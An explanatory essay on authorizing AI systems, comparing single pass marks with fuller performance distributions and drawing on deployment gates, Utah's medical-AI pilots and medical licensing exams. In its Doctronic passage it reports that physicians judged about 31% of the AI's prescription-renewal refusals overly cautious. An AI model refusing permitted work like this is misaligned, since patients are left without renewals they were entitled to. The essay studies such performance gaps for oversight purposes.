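# Pass Marks and Performance Distributions: How Should AI Systems Be Authorized?

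## The question and the argument for looking beyond a pass mark

An authorization of an AI system is permission to use it for a stated purpose. A regulator or the company that built the system can give one. Each authorization has a scope, meaning the tasks, users and settings it covers, and most rest on some test of how well the system performs. The simplest way to use a test is to set a pass mark, which test specialists call a cut score, and authorize every system that reaches it. The alternative is to look at the distribution of results: where the system does badly, how much its results vary when it repeats a task, and how bad its worst results are.

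Professional licensing bodies face the same choice. Two surgeons can pass the same exams and hold the same licence even though one is much worse at a particular operation, and patients can't tell which from the licence. Does a pass mark for AI hide similar differences? If so, are they dangerous, and could an authority do anything useful about them?

### Who gives permission

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software in the United States, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A typical tool reads CT scans. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the FDA's framework suits such tools because testers can measure their performance on a finite set of tasks. It suits a general model much less well, since one model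 may interpret lab results, calculate doses and counsel patients.

Professional boards license people, but they have begun to have a say about AI too. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one AI product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, and for clinical products the medical board's working group gives feedback first. Utah says that signing is not an endorsement, but it is still an authorization in the sense used here, because it lets a named company do a stated thing that the rules would otherwise forbid. Some people want to go further and license clinical AI much as states license doctors, but that proposal remains in dispute.

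In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, considered mandatory certification before release and thought it impractical to require for all AI systems. Many systems are therefore authorized only by the companies that develop or deploy them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 considers a new system acceptable for deployment because testing and field data put its risk score at 0.18.

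### How a deployment gate works

That comparison of 0.18 with 0.25 is a deployment gate, a check that a system must pass before it is released or takes on a new task. Deployment gates all work in much the same way. Someone picks test cases, the system attempts them, a grader marks the attempts, and a formula combines the marks into a number. A rule then determines what happens based on that number.

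*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests goes into production. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs approval from a human operator with the right authority. Below 80%, the software blocks the agent, and the block is built into the underlying infrastructure so that application code cannot bypass it. The gate uses only the overall pass rate.

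Utah applies its gates while the AI is serving real patients. Legion Health, for example, uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its agreement requires a physician to check each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI and the physicians must agree more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians check afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, physicians review a random sample each month. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. These marks are demanding, but four disagreements about the same medicine count the same as four spread across different medicines.

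*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone runs a test. Levy and Perl treat this step as a value judgement. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Aviation already uses such numbers, allowing a flight-control function to fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Levy and Perl complain that no major framework for AI states an acceptable risk in figures, so in many places there is not yet a numerical pass mark for a more elaborate approach to improve on.

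### Mean, variance and tail

The mean is the sum of the results divided by the number of results. Suppose one system succeeds 80% of the time in each of five kinds of task, and another succeeds 100% of the time in three of them, 60% in the fourth and 40% in the fifth. Both systems have a mean of 80%.

Variance measures how spread out results are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. The even system has a variance of zero. The uneven one has distances of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40 points, so its variance is 640. Squaring gives large distances extra weight, and here the one bad result of 40% contributes half the variance. The drawback for safety is that a result far above the mean raises the variance as much as a result equally far below.

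The tail is the small share of results at one extreme, in this case the bad one. For the uneven system, the worst fifth of results comes from the kind of task where it succeeds only 40% of the time.

These are all parts of the competence distribution, which is the full spread of a system's or a person's results over case types, inputs and repeated attempts. A case type is a group of similar tasks or inputs, such as one disease, one language or one road condition. Results can still vary within a case type, for example with the patient or the wording. A language model can also succeed at a task once and fail at the identical task later, because its output depends partly on chance.

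An average mixes these sources of variation together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. An agent with 80% accuracy on ten tasks might solve the same eight every time, and its users could learn not to give it the other two, but they could not learn to avoid random failures. Accuracy also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

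### Two systems with the same score

Now take ten equally common case types and two systems.

| | Success in each of types 1 to 9 | Success in type 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| System B | 100% | 50% | 95% |

With a pass mark of 90%, both systems pass with the same score. If the case types were groups of medicines and the tenth were blood thinners, System B would handle about half of the requests for blood thinners correctly.

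Whether B is worse than A depends on who knows about its weakness and where it is used. An authority that knows about the tenth case type can exclude it from B's scope. B is then flawless at everything it is allowed to do, while A still fails one time in twenty, with no pattern by case type. If nobody knows, people with type-10 cases are exposed to B's failures without warning. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models the gap between benchmark results and results in use, and finds that a system loses more in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. In a clinic full of type-10 patients, B's success rate would be well below 95%.

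The example is easy for the tester because the case types are known in advance and equally common, and the weak spot is very large. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a harder case. The system fails 15% of the time in a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% of the time elsewhere, and the limit is 5%. An audit of 400 randomly chosen cases certifies this system with a probability of about 85%, and an audit of 1,600 cases certifies it almost every time. More testing makes certification more likely because the overall failure rate is below the limit, and a bigger sample shows that more clearly. These calculations are for an invented system, so they don't show how often real systems look like this, but they do show that a larger test of the same kind would not prevent such a system from being certified.

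### A decision and a report

The decision whether to let an AI system do a job more or less has to be yes or no, perhaps with conditions, but the report of the evidence behind it does not. People who argue about pass marks often confuse the two. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) mentions that the FDA requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age. The agency still either approves the drug or turns it down.

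Doctronic, another company with a Utah agreement, shows what a fuller report adds. Its AI handles renewals for a wide range of common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, reported separately for acceptances and denials. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with only 69% of its refusals and thought the rest overly cautious. The combined agreement rate is about 85%, but a regulator couldn't tell from that figure whether the system was renewing medicines too freely or sending too many people to a doctor. The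 91% also needs context, because a second physician reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these figures don't settle how good the system is.

If a report leaves out detailed results, its readers cannot recover them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) looks at an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. In the median comparison, the total score moved by 0.7 percentage points, while results on individual questions moved by an average of 6.8 points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A developer can see from the total whether overall performance fell, but a customer who depends on particular questions cannot see whether those results changed. *The Flaw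 of Averages* (2025) proposes the modest fix of publishing, next to the accuracy figure, a second number for how evenly the model performs across a benchmark's subject areas.

deVadoss asks for more than an extra number. Under the European Union's AI Act, he argues, conformity is a property that a high-risk system has or lacks, whereas it should be a failure rate under a declared mix of cases, with a stated confidence and an expiry date. That would change the report. His proposal also has a threshold, and the answer at the end is still yes or no.

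The rule behind the decision can also change, as it has in Utah. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to qualify for the next phase, in which most renewals no longer wait for a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 within each group of medicines before that group moves on, so blood-pressure renewals no longer count toward the total for antidepressants. For pilots in which the AI itself diagnoses and treats, such as the acne service that TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) covered in October, the office sets two conditions for leaving the first stage, one on average performance and one on the tail of the distribution. The AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed a single "hard stop", a situation such as pregnancy in which it has to block the request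 or hand the patient to a human.

Reporting test results in more detail is much easier to defend than changing the rule for authorizing systems. If testers have already recorded results by case type, publishing them takes little extra work and deprives no one of anything. A new rule will sometimes block a system that the old one would have allowed, and the people who would have benefited from that system will lose those benefits.

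### The argument in five premises

The argument for looking beyond a pass mark goes like this.

1. A pass mark on an average score gives the same answer for systems as different as A and B. It would count against this if real systems with equal averages nearly always had similar weak spots, so that pairs like A and B hardly occurred outside examples.
2. Among licensed professionals, hidden differences of this kind are large and do harm. It would count against this if people who passed the same exam got nearly the same results once their patients, or projects, and their workplaces were comparable.
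3. AI systems have hidden differences at least as serious. It would count against this if their weak spots faded as their averages rose, or if users generally noticed them in time to work around them.
4. Testers can measure these differences at a tolerable cost. It would count against this if the necessary tests were too large for anyone to pay for, and deVadoss puts the price of a guarantee for his one-per-cent group at 31,200 test cases.
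5. A rule that used the measurements would lead to better decisions. It would count against this if such a rule, once in force, kept out useful systems without preventing much harm, or if developers learned to satisfy it without improving anything.

The argument depends less on the premise about professionals than its place in the list suggests. AI systems might vary dangerously even if doctors with the same licence were practically interchangeable, and tests of AI systems could show this directly. If doctors do vary a great deal, a defender of pass marks could reply that societies have known this for generations and have kept the exams. That reply has some force, and the question is then whether patients have any protection against a weak doctor that they would not have against a weak AI system.

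## What a pass mark measures and what it leaves out

The specialists who run professional exams have spent decades working out where to set a pass mark and how far to trust it, and they are open about its weaknesses.

### How an exam gets its pass mark

Licensing bodies generally want an absolute standard, which a candidate meets or misses regardless of how others do. If an exam board instead passed the best 90% of candidates each year, a candidate's result would depend on who else sat the exam. *Standard setting*, which compares two methods, notes that the most widely used way to set an absolute standard is the Angoff method, which the American test specialist William Angoff described in 1971.

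1. The exam board recruits a panel of judges who know the profession.
2. The judges agree on a picture of the minimally competent candidate, an imaginary person who knows just enough to practise.
3. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly.
4. Adding up one judge's probabilities gives the score that this judge expects from the minimally competent candidate.
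5. The average of these scores across the judges becomes the pass mark.

On a five-question test, one judge might put the chances of a correct answer to each question at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to an expected score of 3.5. If two other judges' estimates add up to 3.9 and 3.4, the average is 3.6 out of 5, so the pass mark is 72%.

The minimally competent candidate is hypothetical. Judges often get little more than an instruction to imagine one, according to *Angoff anchor statements*, and *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that they may imagine very different people. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls the probabilities practically impossible to estimate. To avoid estimating probabilities, judges can answer only yes or no for each question. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility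 of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, had 14 panelists try this on South Korea's medical licensing exam, which took five rounds and 800 minutes of meetings.

A pass mark can depend heavily on the method used to set it. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, asked 16 nursing professors to set marks for two mock versions of the Korean nursing exam. The professors arrived at 74.4 and 76.8, while the traditional mark was 60% of the total. A candidate who scores 68% would pass under the traditional mark but fail under either of the professors' marks. There is no true value to check these marks against, so an exam board can at best show that it followed a careful procedure.

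The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams for future doctors, reviews its pass marks about every three years. For the first exam, Step 1, a committee considers the judgements of three independent groups of physicians. It also considers surveys of teachers, licensing officials and candidates, trends in results, and the precision of the scores (USMLE, 2021). The committee raised the mark from 194 to 196 in January 2022 and kept it there at the next review, according to USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024).

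Anyone who sets a deployment gate must similarly imagine the worst system that should get through, which is harder. Judges have taught weak medical students and have some idea which questions they get wrong. They have much less experience of barely adequate AI systems, and a system that fails easy questions while answering hard ones would make their estimates less accurate.

### Making up for a weak area

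Compensatory scoring uses only the total, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Conjunctive scoring requires a candidate to reach a minimum in every area.

Suppose a candidate scores 90% in cardiology, 85% in infectious disease, 85% in surgery and 52% in pharmacology. Her average is 78%. She passes if the rule is an average of at least 75% and fails if the rule is at least 60% in each area. A candidate who scores 70% in every area fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

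The USMLE combines conjunctive and compensatory rules. A doctor must pass every exam in the series, but passing Step 1 depends on a single overall score, so a strong result in physiology can make up for a weak one in pharmacology. The gate for enterprise agents described earlier is compensatory because it uses only the overall pass rate, while Utah's rule against missing even one hard stop is conjunctive.

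Real candidates perform unevenly enough for the choice of pass rule to matter. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports on 13 surgical trainees who each performed at eight simulated stations, most of them operations. The same nine trainees passed whether only the overall mark counted or they also had to pass at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight. Four passed the emergency laparotomy, an urgent operation to open the abdomen, so at least five of the nine who passed overall had failed it. Requiring a pass at all eight stations would have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees, which suggests that such a rule would be too strict or that some of the station marks were wrong.

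*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that, because of measurement error, compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable than requiring students to pass every exam paper. It also mentions that medical educators often feel strongly that students should have to pass every one.

### Luck near the pass mark

In an exam with 200 independent questions and a pass mark of 75%, a candidate needs 150 correct answers to pass. Her true level is the share of all possible questions of this kind that she would get right. If it is 78%, she will average 156 correct answers, but her score will vary with the questions she gets. The standard deviation of her score is √(200 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 5.9 questions, so the pass mark is about one standard deviation below her average. If her scores follow a bell curve, she will fail about 15% of the time,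 even though her true level is above the pass mark.

A candidate whose true level is 72% averages 144 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and passes about 17% of the time. (Counting in whole questions, with exactly 150 as a pass, raises this to 19%.) If he can sit three different versions of the exam, he has more than a 40% chance of passing at least one without learning anything in between.

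A longer exam makes both wrong fails and wrong passes less common. With 800 questions, the candidate at 78% fails about 2% of the time and the one at 72% passes about 3% of the time. Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. If the board keeps 200 questions and raises the mark to 78%, the weaker candidate passes less than 4% of the time, but the stronger one fails nearly half the time. As *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* points out, these errors harm different people. A student who is wrongly failed loses time and perhaps a career, while a wrong pass can endanger patients.

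Reliability is the share of the variance in exam scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than from chance. If candidates' true levels have a standard deviation of 6 points and chance error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the variances are 36 and 9, and the reliability is 36/45, or 0.8. If a more uniform group takes the same exam, with true levels that have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability drops to 0.5 even though each person's score is just as accurate.

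Classification consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same result, pass or fail, on two equivalent versions of an exam. The candidate at 78% would get matching results about three quarters of the time, and a candidate at 90% almost always would. A group of uniformly excellent candidates can therefore have low reliability and nearly perfect consistency. Consistency is more relevant than reliability for a licence, yet *The reliability of the pass/fail decision* finds that examiners hardly ever consider how reliable the decision itself is.

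Measurement error also explains the problem with conjunctive scoring. Divide the 200 questions into ten areas of 20 and take a candidate whose true level is 80% in every area. She has about a 3% chance of failing an overall mark of 75%. But if she must get 70% in each area, she has a 9% chance of failing any given area and a roughly 60% chance of failing at least one. Twenty questions are too few to tell a real weakness from bad luck. An exam board can't add many more, because people get tired and exam days are short. Testers can put far more questions to an AI system, at least where they can write and mark them cheaply, so a conjunctive rule that would be unfair to a medical student might be workable for software.

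### Success on one case and the next

These calculations assume that a candidate has one true level, or at most one per area, but clinical skill also varies from case to case within an area. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978), in *Medical Problem Solving*, observed physicians thinking aloud as they worked through simulated cases. They looked for the general reasoning skills of good diagnosticians, but found that success on one clinical problem was a poor predictor of success on another. Researchers call this case specificity. A doctor who handles a difficult case of chest pain well may be mediocre with a difficult headache.

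Later researchers measured the effect with generalizability studies, which divide the variance in exam scores among its sources. Some of it comes from consistent differences between candidates, and some from candidates doing well on different cases. Differences between examiners and between questions can also contribute. Researchers can then predict how reliable the exam would be with more cases, or with more questions about each case.

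If scores on any two cases have a correlation of *r*, a test with *k* cases has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.2, eight cases give a reliability of 0.67 and sixteen give 0.8. With a correlation of 0.1, a test needs 36 cases to reach 0.8. The score on an exam built around two or three long cases, however realistic, depends mostly on which cases the candidate happened to get.

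*Script Concordance Tests* reports that a written test of clinical judgement with 20 cases of three questions each takes an hour and has a reliability above 0.75. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* studied a Korean practical exam that had been cut from twelve cases to eight. Its reliability stayed at 0.70 or higher as long as each case had more than 21 scored items, and adding items to each case seemed likely to improve reliability more than adding cases. Each case had only one examiner and the analysis left examiners out, so it could not show how much of the variation in scores came from them.

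A highly reliable exam can also leave topics out. Eight cases may rank students much as another eight would and still not include a seizure. Exam boards deal with case specificity by sampling widely and averaging, which is a good way to estimate someone's overall level. But this leaves only a handful of questions on any one case type, so a weakness like System B's can easily go unnoticed.

### From a score to a decision

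The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a way of checking whether a score supports the decisions people base on it. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes two steps. The people who use a test first write down each inference that leads from the score to their decision, then look for evidence for and against each one. *Using Kane’s validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* gives a version with four inferences.

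Scoring is the inference from a candidate's performance to a number. The inference fails if the answer key is wrong or if two examiners would mark the same performance differently.

Generalization is the inference from performance on this set of questions to performance on all the questions the exam might have contained. Chance in which questions were selected weakens this inference. So does having too few cases, because performance on one case may not predict performance on another, a problem known as case specificity.

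Extrapolation is the inference from exam performance to performance in real work. Someone could be very good at multiple-choice questions, which list the possible diagnoses, and less good in a clinic, where the doctor has to think of them. The inference needs evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict later performance. For doctors, patient outcomes provide some of that evidence.

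The last inference, implications, leads to the decision and its consequences. Even when a score forecasts performance well, people can place the pass mark badly or use the score for the wrong purpose.

The evidence for a test can be strong for the early inferences and weak for the later ones. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* applied Kane's scheme to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. Independent examiners agreed well, and there was partial evidence that results would carry over to practice. The paper concludes that the checklist is suitable for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

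The same analysis applies to a deployment gate. If an AI agent passes 95% of its simulated tasks, the decision to release it still depends on how closely the simulation resembles the job, even if the marking is flawless and the sample enormous. Even good evidence for all four inferences might cover only average performance. Proof that systems with higher scores make fewer mistakes overall, for example, would not show that a particular system handles blood thinners safely.

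### Why Step 1 scores disappeared

Step 1 of the USMLE tests the science behind medicine, and American students typically take it before their main clinical training. From 1992 until January 2022, each candidate received a three-digit score. State licensing boards needed to know only whether a candidate had passed, but residency programs, where new doctors train, used the scores to choose among applicants. Because the exam was meant for licensing, its designers aimed for the greatest precision at the pass mark. Residency programs used it to compare people far above that mark, so Kane's last inference failed.

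In March 2019, about 65 people met to discuss the problem, and USMLE published a report of the conference. Students were concentrating on Step 1 at the expense of their other studies, and there were worries about their well-being. Average scores also differed between racial groups, so relying on them made residency programs less diverse. Programs relied on the scores because the average applicant was applying to 90 of them, up from 78 four years earlier, and few other measures allowed a comparison between schools. Many participants thought there might have been no controversy if the score had counted for 10% or even 25% of the decision, but some programs rejected everyone below a certain score.

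The participants considered reporting scores in broad bands or combining several exams into one score. They also warned that removing scores without other reforms could create new problems. In February 2020, the USMLE program announced that it would report Step 1 results only as pass or fail, and USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) set the change for January 26, 2022. Candidates who pass now receive only the word "Pass". Those who fail still learn how far they fell short and which subjects they were weak in.

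First-time pass rates fell around this time, as USMLE's *Performance Data* shows.

| Year | MD students, US and Canadian schools | Students from schools elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98% | 87% |
| 2021 | 96% | 82% |
| 2022 | 93% | 74% |
| 2023 | 92% | 72% |
| 2024 | 91% | 73% |
| 2025 | 93% | 75% |

(In 2025 the USMLE moved Canadian schools into the right-hand column.)

Students may have worked less once a high score brought no reward, but the decline has other possible causes. It began during the pandemic, before the change, and the pass mark rose on the same day that USMLE stopped reporting scores. USMLE attributes part of the increase in failures to the higher mark.

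Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, compared the effort of 256 students at one medical school who took Step 1 before it became pass/fail with that of 193 who took it afterwards. Eight of the earlier students failed at the first attempt, as did 14 of the later ones. The later students completed 26% more practice questions by October. In early November they took an exam to check that they were ready, and those who passed it completed 36% fewer questions over November and December than the earlier students had. This looks like students easing off once they expected to pass, but both groups completed nearly the same total number of practice questions, so the study is weak evidence that the later students worked less overall.

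Clearer evidence of reduced effort comes from outside medicine. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, in *Making the (Letter) Grade*, studied a college that introduced mandatory pass/fail courses for first-semester students while instructors kept recording letter grades. The recorded grades fell by 23% of a standard deviation, and the economists concluded that students were probably trying less hard. Medical schools that grade their early courses pass/fail have not seen lower licensing scores, according to Khorsand Askari, Wunderly and Shabpiray (2026), in *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform*. But the studies they cite for this finding are from 2018 or earlier, when students still had a Step 1 score to work for.

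Residency programs still needed a way to choose among applicants. Khorsand Askari and colleagues find that the emphasis has moved to clinical grades and to Step 2 CK, a later exam in the series that still has a numerical score. NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024) reports that in a 2024 survey of program directors, which only 18% answered, 90% of respondents said they considered whether an applicant had passed Step 1. The American Medical Association's *After Step 1 scoring change, what residency programs look for now* adds that 30% of programs required a target score on Step 2 CK from applicants with an American MD. In response, Step 2 CK scores among American MDs applying to radiology rose by about half a standard deviation in four years. A physician in Radiology Business' *New data show radiology program directors favoring this factor when selecting residents* attributes the rise to harder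 study.

The benefits for students are less obvious. Khorsand Askari and colleagues think stress may have shifted from early medical school to later stages. *Impact of USMLE Step 1 transition to pass/fail scoring system* still found high anxiety and poor sleep among students after the change. Clinical grades have problems too, since schools award them by different standards and assessors can be biased.

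State boards lost nothing they needed for licensing when Step 1 stopped reporting numeric scores, a fact that defenders of a simple pass mark can cite. The Step 1 scores also weigh against the view that publishing more detail is harmless. An authority that publishes detailed results for AI systems should expect hospitals and other buyers to rank the systems by them, even on differences too small for the test to measure.

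## Medical exams and the differences among licensed doctors

When Step 1 scores disappeared, residency programs lost something useful only if people with higher scores become better doctors. Kane calls this inference from the exam to real work extrapolation. Most of the evidence from patients' outcomes is recent. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018) could cite only one study comparing exam scores with patients' outcomes, a 2014 study of doctors who had trained abroad and then practised in the United States. About a decade after the exam, patients of the doctors with lower USMLE scores died more often.

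### Scores and deaths

In *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care*, Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues (2024) examined 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019. The patients had heart failure, a heart attack, a stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the 1,765 doctors in charge were family physicians or general internists. The researchers combined each doctor's scores on three USMLE exams and adjusted for characteristics of the patients, doctors and hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's combined score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. It was also associated with 1.3% shorter stays, a difference the researchers thought too small to matter in practice.

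The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Only about 2.7% of these patients died, so 5.5% lower odds means almost the same as 5.5% fewer deaths. A score one standard deviation higher therefore corresponds to about 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) runs a different exam, which doctors take after residency. Those who pass become board-certified, a qualification that hospitals and insurers look for but that is separate from the licence. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients. They looked at 455,120 hospital stays by people on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, and compared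 doctors in the same hospital.

Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference is about 3 deaths per 1,000. By day 30 the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about 3 per 1,000. This suggests that the extra early deaths weren't just deaths that would have happened a week or two later anyway, although the 30-day estimate is imprecise.

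Gray and colleagues also looked at milestone ratings, which supervisors give residents at the end of training, and found no link with any outcome. For example, patients of highly rated doctors had 2.7% more deaths within a week than patients of poorly rated ones, with a confidence interval from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more. This is surprising because supervisors see residents treat real patients, not just answer exam questions.

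The ratings do predict patient complaints. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, studied 9,340 physicians and found that those whose supervisors had rated them below the graduation target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. A doctor can evidently keep patients alive but communicate poorly with them, or the reverse, and no single measure captures both skills.

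### Complaints and discipline

Canada began testing communication in 1993, when the Medical Council of Canada introduced a practical exam with 20 cases. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the exam in its first years and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Over up to 12 years of practice, regulators investigated and upheld 696 complaints against these doctors. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more upheld complaints, or about 17% more per standard deviation.

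Only three or four of the 20 cases tested communication, and the reliability of the communication score was between 0.25 and 0.50. At least half of the score's variance was therefore due to chance, and a more reliable measure would presumably have predicted complaints better. The score was only weakly related to medical knowledge, with a correlation of 0.23 with the written exam even after correction for unreliability. Adding the two scores together would therefore lose a good deal of information.

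In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions* found that doctors who did poorly in the exams for general practitioners and hospital physicians were more likely to be sanctioned later by their regulator. For the United States, USMLE's *New Study* (2023) cites earlier work linking exam results with disciplinary action by state medical boards. Cuddy, Young and colleagues examined that link in 2017.

### A floor or a slope

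Reporting only a pass or fail makes most sense if doctors below a certain level of competence are dangerous and those above it all do about equally well. If outcomes instead improve steadily with the score, an authority that reports only passes throws away useful information about doctors at every level.

A later study led by Gray covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and more than 260,000 Medicare hospital stays (ABIM, 2025). The hospitalists had taken the board's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, in which certified doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months. Doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 stays than doctors in the bottom quarter. The two middle quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths than the bottom quarter, according to Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, which is highly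 critical of the study. The top three quarters therefore did about equally well.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and deaths fall in a straight line as scores rise. With a gap of 4.1 deaths between the top and bottom quarters, the second-lowest quarter should then have about 1.5 fewer deaths than the lowest, and the third-lowest about 2.6 fewer than the lowest. The actual figures look much more like a floor than a steady slope. But the confidence intervals for the middle quarters both run from 0.6 to 7.1 fewer deaths, so they easily include the values a slope would produce.

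The Canadian results suggest something similar. Tamblyn and colleagues thought complaints might become frequent below some minimum level of communication skill, and tested for such a threshold. Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarises the finding as a link between communication scores and complaints that held especially among the lowest scorers.

Even if there is a floor, it may not be at the pass mark. The bottom quarter of the hospitalists in the ABIM study had already passed their exams. A defender of pass marks could take this as a reason to raise the mark, but excluding a quarter of practising hospitalists would leave many patients without a doctor.

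Researchers can test the pass mark itself by comparing doctors who are board-certified with those who aren't, but the older studies have conflicting results. According to *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a 2013 review, one study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks found that certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often, but their patients were just as likely to die. Another study of heart attacks found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients.

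### Objections to the studies

In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, the physician Bryan Carmody lists nine criticisms of the Pennsylvania study. Sensible Medicine makes several of the same criticisms of Gray's second study.

Both critics raise the study's funding. The Pennsylvania researchers had ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps to run the USMLE, and candidates' exam fees paid for the research. Carmody worries about the many choices researchers have to make when they analyse data like these, though he doesn't allege misconduct. He cites an experiment in which 29 teams received the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly fewer red cards, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds. Only the NBME has the exam scores, so nobody outside it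 can check how far the Pennsylvania result depends on such choices.

There has been one reanalysis, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025). It used a method that better accounts for how patients cluster under doctors and doctors cluster in hospitals, and found 6% lower odds of death per standard deviation increase in score, almost the same as before. But this team also worked within the NBME. Sensible Medicine points out that Gray's second study had four authors, three of whom were ABIM employees. The Canadian evidence is a little more independent, since Tamblyn and most of her colleagues worked for universities or regulators, although three worked for the council that runs the exam.

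Carmody's most basic objection is that several doctors care for each hospital patient. Partners cover nights and weekends, specialists give advice, radiologists read the scans, and an intensive care team may take over. Sensible Medicine likewise argues that specialists probably matter more than the hospitalist for patients sick enough to die within a week. Care is clearly shared in this way, but sharing would normally make a real link between exam scores and patient outcomes look weaker. If colleagues actually treated half of the patients listed under a doctor, and their scores were unrelated to the doctor's own, the measured effect would be about half the true one. Attributing patients to the wrong doctor creates a false effect only if doctors with high scores also have better colleagues.

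They may well have better colleagues. Residency programs select on scores, so a small advantage in an exam can lead to better training, then a better job in a better hospital. Carmody suspects that medical school prestige, or even a doctor's grades in organic chemistry, would predict patients' deaths just as well. He also notes that the Pennsylvania model gives female doctors 18% lower odds of losing a patient, a much larger difference than the one for exam scores, and reads this as a sign that the model has missed something. (Women might also simply be better at this work, so the figure isn't decisive.)

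ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) answers that its researchers compared doctors within the same hospital, as Gray's first study did. That accounts for the quality of the hospital but not of earlier training. It also seems to make the effect smaller. On a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter, so an 8% difference in deaths between them is only about 3% per standard deviation, compared with 5.5% or 6% in Pennsylvania. This comparison is rough because the exams and outcomes differ, but one would expect a smaller effect if Carmody's objection is right.

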